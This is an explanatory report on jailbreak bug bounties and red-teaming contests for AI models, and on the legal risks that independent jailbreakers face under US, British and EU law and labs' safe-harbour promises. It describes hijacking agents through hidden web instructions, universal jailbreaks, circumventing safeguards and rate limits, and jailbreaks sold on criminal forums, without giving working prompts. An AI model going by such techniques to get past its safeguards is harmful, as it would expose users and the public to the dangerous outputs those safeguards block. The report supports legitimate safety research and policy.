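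Contests give many people a reason to attack the same target at once. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan reopened its Arena on October 20 with $300,000 in prizes and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants tried to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in web pages and other material. As in Meta's and Google's own bounties, the money went towards protecting users from attackers.

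Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models. When the company's Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than attacking a chatbot. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged.

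Gray Swan tries to train replacements by offering beginners' challenges and certificates and inviting top performers to join real testing work. In its private contests, vetted participants sign NDAs and sometimes attack models without safeguards. The prospect of a job can make a contest worthwhile for someone who would earn little from prizes. But in a similar scheme at Uber, Maillart and colleagues saw a risk that people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

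### The harms that nobody pays for

Bounty hunters look for the harms that a programme's rules cover. To test the effect of instructions alone, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions limits which harms an exercise can reveal. Their attackers were AI models, but people competing for a prize have an even stronger reason to stay within the rules.

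A jailbreaker can earn up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak and nothing for most others. The lab then collects a lot of evidence about biology and may mistake a lack of reports in other areas for safety. Google's experience suggests that raising the top prize could widen this gap by drawing people away from neighbouring problems.

Labs pay for reports of attackers hijacking a user's agent or stealing their data, but seldom for reports of the model itself doing the damage, for instance by encouraging a distressed person to harm themselves or by treating job applicants differently because of their race. Companies also disagree about how far to protect users from attackers. GitHub, the software-hosting company, generally holds users responsible if they give an AI tool material that turns out to contain hidden instructions.

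A few organisations have offered bias bounties, which pay outsiders to identify unfair treatment by AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists Twitter's contest on its photo-cropping software and one by the group Queer in AI. Bias is harder to prove than a jailbreak because one bad answer may be chance, so a finder usually needs many comparisons to show a pattern.

Larger prizes probably wouldn't help much with these harms. Ordinary users are the most likely to encounter them, and they resemble the incidental finders Wang and colleagues describe. A simple form and a modest payment for useful reports would suit these users better than a $50,000 contest.

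### When AI writes the reports

An open channel is only useful if someone can read what comes in. Bugcrowd says AI has made convincing reports easy to write but no easier to check. In March 2026 it said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), by the security company Wordfence, reports that the share of hunters in its WordPress bounty program who said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring.

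The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, normally found about 15% of the reports submitted to their bug bounty valid. In 2025 that share fell to 5% as the number of reports reached a record. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), they ended the bounty at the start of February 2026, but reports kept arriving at the same rate or faster. When a report takes almost no effort to produce, even a small chance of credit may lead people to send one.

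*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes more and better reports after the project returned to HackerOne in March. Worthless reports were no longer the problem, but the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. HackerOne's customers are also struggling to keep up. They fix critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, yet their backlog of valid, unresolved reports has grown by 131%.

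Some programmes have responded by restricting reports from newcomers. Node.js, which maintains software for running web applications, received over 30 reports in a month around the new year, more than its volunteers could handle. In February it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from people without a track record and told them to contact the team on Slack instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

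GitHub kept its public programme open but made its rates less generous from July 27. It announced the change alongside a permanent invitation-only programme (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public programme used to pay $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers can now submit up to four reports while they establish a record. A hunter qualifies for the better-paid programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

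This arrangement makes sense for people who hunt regularly, because they can qualify for the private rate. It is less attractive to someone with one important discovery, who receives a third of that rate or less and may have nothing to submit afterwards. Many independent jailbreakers could be in that position. A lab that copies GitHub's design could pay by the quality of the finding, whoever sent it, and reserve faster replies and closer access for regulars.

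Oyama and colleagues modelled what happens when entry rules drive away skilled hunters along with time-wasters. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to nine. When reports cost nothing to check, the company's profit fell by about 3%, because attackers found more flaws first. As checking became more expensive, the loss shrank and eventually became a gain. For companies that would suffer more from an attack, checking had to be more expensive before stricter rules raised profit.

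The model doesn't include the AI flood, and its numbers depend on assumed values. But its logic suggests that labs worried about catastrophic misuse should be slow to close their channels. Labs also have an advantage over curl, because a computer can run a submitted jailbreak against a set of test questions and grade the answers. Automatic graders miss some real jailbreaks, so a lab would still need people to check a sample of rejected submissions.

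### Can a bounty outbid criminals?

Criminals trade jailbreaks, but little is known about what they pay. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that a forum user said sellers were offering low-cost prompts through Telegram. One seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but listed no prices. Another person claimed to have got around some of Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release and posted the method for others to use. ZeroFox, which sells intelligence about such threats, did not verify that any of these jailbreaks worked.

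Prices for software flaws are an imperfect guide. Research cited by Oyama and colleagues indicates that underground markets pay about as much as legitimate bounties or more. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy the rarest flaws tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, but they want only a few types. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Hunters might be selling banks' flaws elsewhere, but banks may also have better security.

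The easiest model to break probably limits what a jailbreak is worth for everyday crime. By FAR.AI's estimates, Grok 4.5 is hundreds of times cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A fraudster who can use Grok, or an open-weight model with its refusals removed, has little reason to pay thousands for access to a stronger one. A bounty of $35,000 or $50,000 would pay more than a single sale at low prices, but a seller can sell the same prompt many times. At $50 each, 1,000 sales would match OpenAI's top reward, without the seller having to sign an NDA or answer five biology questions.

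A lab can disrupt the sale of jailbreaks without outbidding every buyer. If one person who knows a technique reports it, the lab can block it for everyone, and it loses its value to sellers. The more widely a jailbreak circulates, the more likely someone is to report it. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, based on work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, argues that price alone doesn't control the market for software vulnerabilities, and that paying for better discovery tools is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stockpiles. For AI labs, that would mean funding automated tools for finding jailbreaks as well as prizes.

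Neither approach works well against a buyer who keeps the jailbreak secret and wants something only the best models can do. A government or a well-funded group could offer far more than $50,000.

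## What legal risks does an independent jailbreaker run?

An independent jailbreaker who tests from their own account and reports the result is much more likely to lose the account than to face a lawsuit or prosecution. The legal risk is greater for someone who returns after a ban, uses another person's login, or obtains material that is illegal to make or keep.

| Source of risk | What could trigger it | Risk to a tester who uses their own account and reports the flaw |
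|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Asking for forbidden answers or getting round safeguards | Losing the account is a real possibility, a lawsuit unlikely |
| Computer-crime law | Access without permission | Low, but higher after a ban |
| Section 1201 of the US copyright act | Breaking a technical lock on copyrighted software | Very low for prompts |
| Laws against certain material | Making sexual images of children or, in Britain, keeping information useful to terrorists | Serious, and good intentions may be no defence |

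### Breaking the terms of service

Anyone who opens an account with a lab agrees to its usage policy. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that breaching this policy also breaches the terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or suing. They found that leading companies' terms ruled out independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Jailbreakers will therefore usually be in breach as soon as they start testing.

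Companies do close testers' accounts, and Longpre and colleagues report suspensions without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Their example is Reid Southen, a film artist and one of their co-authors, who showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Southen and Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that Midjourney banned him after his first results, and again when he opened a new account to continue. Southen was looking for copyright problems, and a jailbreaker's requests for dangerous answers would probably look worse to a company's monitors.

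A hobbyist who gets banned loses a subscription, while a professional researcher may lose a tool that several other projects depend on. Better safeguards also raise the risk of a ban, because a tester needs more attempts to break the model, and each one may trip the lab's monitors.

A lawsuit for breach of contract is much less likely. The lab would have to show that the breach caused it a loss, most individuals couldn't pay much, and suing someone who had reported a danger would look bad. But labs do bring up their terms in disputes that are already under way. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times, which was suing it over copyright, had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. OpenAI made this argument in its defence and did not sue the newspaper over the prompts. The case suggests that a lab may call adversarial prompting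 "hacking" when the results could cost it money.

### What counts as unauthorised access?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), lets the government prosecute and victims sue. To win a lawsuit, a company must show that someone intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information as a result. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). That threshold is fairly easy to meet, because the reasonable cost of responding to an offence counts towards it. If staff time costs $150 an hour, 34 hours of investigation would be enough.

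So the outcome would probably depend on what "authorisation" means. In the leading case, Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant had not broken the CFAA when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the ruling, people exceed their authorised access when they enter off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they have an improper purpose for looking at information they are allowed to see.

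This helps jailbreakers, because they are allowed to send text to the model, and the lab objects to the purpose of the text and the content of the reply. A lab could argue that its safety classifier is a barrier, and that anyone who gets round it has entered an off-limits part of the system. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers matter or whether limits in contracts and policies do too, so neither side can be sure of winning. The lab's argument would be strongest if the tester had extracted something stored in a closed part of its system, such as another customer's data, and weaker if the model had composed the answer on the spot.

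In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that collecting publicly available data was not access without authorisation. That ruling is little help to most jailbreakers, since the leading models usually require an account. According to a summary in *Policy Pulse*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr reads hiQ as treating a login requirement as the sign that information is private.

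The other decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures, makes a ban legally important. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even if users have shared their passwords with that party, and that access after a cease-and-desist letter (a formal demand to stop) was unauthorised. Closing an account is not quite the same as sending such a letter, but a tester who returns under a new name after a ban knows that the company has said no, and would find it much harder to argue that they had permission.

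### Amazon v. Perplexity

The newest major case concerns AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. Amazon said this broke its terms and that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

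The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. Cooley explains that the judges took "access" to mean a person, rather than a software tool, entering a computer system. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's own computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

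The August ruling stands, but it is only a preliminary judgment about who is likely to win, and the case has gone back to the lower court. The judges also left open breach-of-contract claims, the kind a lab could most easily bring against a jailbreaker.

The decision helps people who build automated jailbreaking tools more than people who run them. If someone publishes such a tool and others run it from their own computers and accounts, the users are probably the ones who "access" the lab's systems. A company that sends the attacks from its own servers has less protection. If a tester jailbreaks an agent and directs it at a stranger's website to see if it will break in, then by the court's reasoning the tester, rather than the software, may well be the one who accessed the site, and the site's owner never agreed to any test. People who study hacking jailbreaks can avoid most of this risk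 by attacking only computers they own or have permission to attack.

### Would the Justice Department prosecute?

Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues reproduce the definition of such research, which covers access solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

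It is unclear which harmful answers count as security flaws. A jailbreak that makes a guarded model write malware fits the category reasonably well, because the tester has defeated a protective measure and the result threatens other computers. A test of whether a model treats job applicants differently by race fits badly, and jailbreaks that produce weapons advice fall somewhere in between. About four years after the policy appeared, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it, so it had begun asking companies to make their own promises.

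The policy also has limits that apply to every kind of tester. It guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can still prosecute under its own law. The department can also change the policy.

Companies have already used these laws against people who bypassed AI safeguards. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, among other claims, for using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and generate harmful images. The group was also selling access to others, so the case is weak evidence of how Microsoft would treat an honest researcher. The stolen credentials make the CFAA claim far easier to establish, because the group had no permission to use the service at all. None of the cases discussed here was brought against someone who jailbroke a model from their own account to report the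 flaw.

### Does a jailbreak break a digital lock?

Section 1201 of US copyright law, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, generally forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Congress was worried about people copying films and software, but a model's software may also be copyrighted, and its safeguards at least somewhat resemble access controls. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions.

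In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and others wanted it to cover more than bias. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) argued that it should protect independent testing for discrimination and other harmful outputs. Security research already had an exemption, but supporters of the new one feared that the existing exemption would not cover these subjects.

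The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records the arguments on both sides. Supporters said that account requirements, limits on the number of requests and automated blocks hindered testing. They argued that the research copied very little, and that any copying was fair use because it produced new information about a system's faults. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

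The opponents included a trade group for app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that an exemption for "AI systems" would soon reach disc players and televisions, since manufacturers were adding AI to them. They also said that legislators should settle AI policy. Their best argument was that the supporters had not identified any lock that a tester needed to break. The Copyright Office also had difficulty identifying one. At the hearing in April 2024, officials asked the supporters what the copyrighted work was, what measure protected it and how a tester would get round it (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024).

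The Office refused the exemption that October. It agreed that the research was important but concluded that the conduct described to it did not appear to involve section 1201. It thought the platforms' terms of service, and the way platforms enforced them, held researchers back. An exemption from copyright law would not stop a lab from closing a researcher's account.

For jailbreakers, this refusal was better than it sounds. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, whose co-author Harley Geiger testified for the Hacking Policy Council, lists three techniques that the Office placed outside section 1201:

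- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests

Cohen's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* likewise says that the ruling reduced researchers' legal risk. But courts interpret statutes for themselves, and Microsoft made its copyright-act claim two months after the Office's ruling. The ruling also doesn't cover every technique. Someone who breaks encryption to reach a model's files could still violate section 1201, especially if the research is not about security. Opening a new account after a ban, the second item on the list, is lawful under section 1201, but Power Ventures makes it risky under the CFAA.

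A new round is under way, and petitions closed on August 24, 2026. On October 28, the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing all the existing exemptions, including the one for security research, except a contested one for repairing medical devices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, including the medical one. The Office's overview does not give the subject of most classes, so it is unclear whether AI research is being considered again. Supporters of the new requests have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027.

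If AI researchers have asked again for an exemption, they will need a specific case where section 1201, and not a lab's terms, prevents the work. They lacked one in 2024, and the Copyright Office's reasoning makes this very hard to show for ordinary jailbreak prompts.

### When the answer itself is illegal

Legal risk can come from the answer itself as well as from how the tester gets it. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because they are illegal to make or keep however the tester obtained them.

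US federal law covers computer-generated sexual images that look like photographs of real children, and a separate law covers obscene drawings and other artificial images of children. Neither law has a general exception for people testing an AI system. Someone charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence was not written for researchers, who would normally need many attempts to measure how often a safeguard fails.

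Prosecutors have used these laws against people who make such images with AI. In 2024 they charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of generating them with Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of private possession on constitutional grounds but let the more serious charges go ahead. Anderegg was not a tester, but his case shows that having made the images with AI is not a defense to most of the charges. A sensible researcher wouldn't rely on the dismissal of the possession charge.

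Testing whether a model will generate child abuse images carries much more legal risk for outsiders than for labs. A lab can check whether its filter blocks a request without letting the model generate the image. Someone using the public product can't turn off image generation, so they may commit an offence in discovering that the filter fails. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council mentioned tests for synthetic child abuse material in its case for a section 1201 exemption. But an exemption from copyright law would not have made the images legal.

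In Britain, it is an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including an artificial one that looks like a photograph, so someone testing whether a model will produce one could break the law. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

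Advance authorisation suits this subject because ministers can check who the testers are and how they store and destroy what they find. It doesn't help an unaffiliated person who comes across the problem by chance. The safest course for that person is to stop, keep no copies beyond what the law allows, and report the problem to the police or a recognised hotline, without trying to reproduce it for the lab.

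Weapons advice can also be illegal to keep in Britain. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists academic research and journalism as examples. A university researcher with a written plan would probably be safe, but a hobbyist with a folder of screenshots about chemical weapons might have to persuade a jury that they had a reasonable excuse, even though a lab would want those screenshots as evidence.

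US law on weapons instructions depends more on intent. It is a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instructions to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them in one. A private report to a lab falls well outside that law. Posting the model's full answer online wouldn't necessarily be a crime either, but it would be much harder to defend, legally and morally.

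### Britain and the European Union

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, makes it an offence to access a program or data knowingly without permission. The offence carries up to two years in prison and has no public-interest defence. A jailbreaker with a valid account could argue, as in the United States, that the lab had given permission. The lab could reply that its terms never permitted this kind of use.

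Security researchers have campaigned for years for a defence in the Act. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that Parliament had still not scheduled time for this reform. A separate cyber security bill was moving through Parliament, but it deals with the resilience of important networks and would not protect researchers. Campaigners described the defence under discussion as narrow. It would cover a small part of professional security testing and exclude bug-bounty hunting and developing demonstration exploits. If that version became law, independent jailbreakers would probably gain very little.

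The EU has no single rule for testers. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise accessing a computer system "without right" by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Each country decides what else to punish and whether to protect researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who meet certain conditions, including prompt reporting to the national cyber authority.

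A newer EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires every member country to appoint a coordinator for vulnerability reports, and its preamble encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Many governments have been slow to implement the directive. In July 2026, the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for not having fully put it into national law, almost two years after the deadline. In September, the Cyber Resilience Act also began to require manufacturers to report some vulnerabilities, but this requirement does not protect the people who find them.

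NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that helps with hacking might qualify, but one that helps with a biological weapon probably would not. European testers therefore face much the same gap in protection as American ones, because the protections were written for software flaws and it is unclear which harmful answers they cover.

### Does legal risk put researchers off?

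Campaigners for better protection say these risks have a chilling effect, leading people to avoid useful research or keep quiet about it. Longpre and colleagues make the most detailed case that this happens in AI research. They describe researchers who wait to see what happens to others before starting, or who share results only with close contacts. Some may choose safer subjects, such as testing text when testing images or tools would reveal more.

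If that last effect is common, it matters more than a simple fall in the number of tests, because the missing tests would be the ones on the most dangerous behaviour. But the evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues. They are experienced testers who know the problem at first hand, so their account is good evidence that the effect exists. It is poor evidence of how large the effect is, because they didn't count how many people had changed their plans and were arguing for a reform that would benefit them.

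Surveys have measured legal worries among software security researchers, though not about AI. A US government working group published a survey in 2016 in which 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, while 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Many researchers therefore worry about the law but still report flaws. In Britain, a 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign and the trade body techUK found that 80% of cyber security professionals had worried about breaking the law in their research. CyberUp wants to change the Computer Misuse Act, and people with strong views about the Act were probably more likely to respond.

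The Copyright Office's ruling gives the claim some support. The Office had no reason to exaggerate the problem, and it accepted that terms of service and their enforcement restrict AI research. But it relied on what supporters of the exemption had told it, and did not estimate how much research had been lost.

Plenty of jailbreak research gets published, so the law doesn't stop independent testing altogether. Longpre and colleagues cite dozens of papers by outsiders, and Barton-Cooper wrote publicly about his tests. But abandoned projects leave no papers, so we can't tell from published work how many people gave up. The people who publish may also be unusually secure. A professor or an employee of a safety organisation can usually find a lawyer and another way to access the model, while a student on a visa has more to lose from even an empty threat.

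A better survey would ask people who test AI models which projects they dropped or changed in the past year, and why. It would separate fear of losing an account from fear of being sued or prosecuted, since these call for different remedies. It would also need to reach people who considered this work but never started, perhaps through university departments and hacking competitions. Until someone runs such a survey, the most plausible reading is that account bans deter more jailbreakers than the CFAA does, because bans are the penalty companies actually use and can come without warning in the middle of a project.

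## Would a safe harbour remove those risks?

A safe harbour would remove some of those risks. A lab can promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith, and not to close their accounts, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or make an illegal image legal to keep. Most of labs' published promises cover only ordinary security flaws. They also deal mainly with lawsuits, although jailbreakers are much more likely to be banned.

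### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to adopt a legal and a technical safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The signatories pointed out that people who look for security flaws could rely on company promises, clear norms for disclosure and the Justice Department's policy, while people who tested AI for other dangers had few such protections.

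Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise to:

- bring or threaten no legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules
- treat the research as authorised under hacking law, and make no claim under section 1201
- waive any terms of service that forbid the research
- make the tester's good faith known if somebody else sues

The promise would cover every kind of output the company's usage policy forbids, so it would clearly cover jailbreaks. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

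The technical safe harbour covers testers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith testers, let them appeal against a suspension, and reinstate those it had suspended wrongly. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of the legal safe harbour to be that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Testers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Protection would depend on that conduct rather than on who they were, so a hobbyist could in principle qualify as easily as a professor.

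Decisions about accounts have to be much faster than a court case. One suggestion is for universities, non-profits or a government research programme to approve the testers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. If companies won't give up that much control, researchers could register their projects in advance, giving their names, institution, topic and timetable. When a lab's monitors flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and check that the requests fitted the stated topic. Researchers who still lost their accounts could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within perhaps 30 days.

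This scheme would leave out many independent jailbreakers. The company could suspend anyone who hadn't registered, and would also consider whether the account belonged to a recognised research institution. Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak while building something else, so he would have had no reason to register beforehand. A hobbyist may have no institution to name. The general promise to reinstate good-faith testers would cover both, but the detailed procedure mainly suits academics.

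### What the labs have promised

Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven companies for the proposal. Anthropic and Meta had promised not to sue over security research, but each kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed adversarial attacks as long as testers reported any forbidden output immediately, but made no explicit legal promise.

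OpenAI went furthest, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though it was unclear exactly what these covered. Even a good legal promise did not guarantee that researchers would keep their accounts. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

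Anthropic's promise has changed little since. In its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic again promises not to take legal action over research done in good faith, "in our sole determination", and does not mention keeping accounts open. The rules exclude jailbreaks, so someone who emails one to Anthropic, as the company asks, is outside the safe harbour and is relying on the company's goodwill.

Simply adding jailbreaks to the existing promise wouldn't work well either. Anthropic tells security researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. One harmful answer may be enough to prove a narrow jailbreak, but proving a universal one takes successes on many different requests, so a tester could easily go further than the rule seems to allow.

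People accepted into Anthropic's biology bounty are better protected because Anthropic authorises their red-teaming in advance. This comes close to a technical safe harbour, but they have to sign Anthropic's NDA.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In 2024, it reasonably withheld its safe harbour from anyone who used threats or extortion when reporting a flaw. When it announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks and neither repeated nor withdrew its broader promise from 2024. A jailbreaker would be wise to ask for written confirmation before relying on that promise.

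Google and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes. Safe harbours usually protect research that follows a programme's rules, so one attached to either programme might not cover a jailbreak, even if the company only meant to refuse payment and had no wish to sue.

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, offered the least reassurance. In a notice that expired in June 2026, the company made no promise not to sue people who report jailbreaks. It told participants in its security bounty that they took part at their own risk, and it capped any damages they could recover from the company at $200.

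Microsoft was not in the 2024 survey, but its subsidiary GitHub makes one of the stronger promises to security researchers. GitHub won't take legal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. Before it shares non-identifying details of a report with another affected company, it gets that company to promise not to pursue legal action against the finder. This protects people who take part in GitHub's bounty, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to anything over its own AI models. AI labs could usefully seek the same promise from other companies before sharing jailbreak reports, because a report often concerns several companies.

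### HackerOne's standard for AI research

HackerOne has written standard safe harbour promises that any of its customers can adopt instead of drafting their own. It introduced the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* for security research in 2022 and the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* in January 2026. The table compares the two.

| Clause | Security research, 2022 | AI research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
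| What testers may look for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
| Their purpose | Solely to test, investigate or correct the flaw | Much the same, without the word "solely" |
| Who should mainly benefit | That class of products or services, or its users | The AI system or its users |
| Terms of service | The company waives any that conflict | The company grants an exemption "on a limited basis" |
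| Legal action | The company won't sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections | The same |
| Claims by others | The company will make the tester's good faith known | The same, if the tester asks and the company has the information |
| Main condition | An honest effort to follow the programme's guidelines | A report to the company while the programme is active |
| Adoption | On by default for new programmes | The company has to opt in |

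The words "unintended outcome" make the biggest difference because they cover weapons advice and racial bias, which fit awkwardly into the Justice Department's definition of security research. Dropping "solely" helps too, because many testers also hope to get a publication or a job from their work.

Some of the new wording is narrower, though. The company promises to protect research "reported to us", so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who has found nothing yet, or whom the lab catches halfway through. HackerOne warns customers that tying protection to the moment of submission can create uncertainty about earlier work.

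The clause on who should benefit also fits jailbreaks poorly. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons endangers the public far more than the model's users. A lab would probably accept that fixing it makes the AI system safer, but naming the public in the clause would remove any doubt. The earlier version protected research that benefits a whole class of products, and that wording better suits a study comparing several companies' models.

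HackerOne gives three examples of conduct that may fall outside the promise:

- withholding findings until someone pays
- doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data
- copying an AI system to build a competitor

It advises testers to ask the company first if they are unsure about anything else. That is sensible for a planned study but not much use to someone who has already found a jailbreak by accident.

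HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that the company alone shouldn't decide whether a tester acted in good faith. It says that if the company and tester can't agree, they should look to common standards, and that the company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. But HackerOne put these rules in its advice to customers, not in the statement that customers adopt, and it doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute.

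Neither version mentions account bans. A company that exempts a tester from its terms gives up its usual reason for closing the tester's account, but its automated monitors may still close it, and the company hasn't promised to reopen it.

There is little sign that frontier labs have adopted the AI version. HackerOne (2026) named no AI developer among the safe harbour's adopters at launch, although it listed Anthropic as a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty in May 2026 shows neither the AI version nor the 2022 version in force. An older disclosure programme, which Anthropic had by then closed and merged into the bounty, had the 2022 version. Anthropic may have preferred its own wording, or the blank entries may be an oversight.

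HackerOne could test whether its standard changes what people report, which would give better evidence than either side of the safe-harbour debate has now. Companies have to opt in, so they will adopt the standard at different times. HackerOne could compare how the number and type of AI reports change when a company adopts it with how they change over the same period at similar companies that haven't adopted it yet.

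### How far each promise reaches

The table assumes that the tester acts in good faith and reports the jailbreak to the lab.

| Promise | Lawsuit by the lab | Prosecution | Account ban | Third party's claim | Liability for an unlawful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal safe harbour | Protected | Helps against hacking charges | Not protected | The lab vouches for the tester | Not protected |
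| Proposed technical safe harbour | Not protected | Not protected | Largely protected, with an appeal | Not protected | Not protected |
| HackerOne's AI version | Protected | Helps against hacking charges | No promise | The lab vouches for the tester on request | Not protected |
| HackerOne's 2022 version | Doubtful for most jailbreaks | Doubtful | No promise | Doubtful | Not protected |
| Anthropic's public bounty rules | Jailbreaks excluded | Not protected | No promise | Not protected | Not protected |
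| OpenAI's 2024 promise | Probably protected, if still in force | May help against hacking charges | Unclear | Not protected | Not protected |

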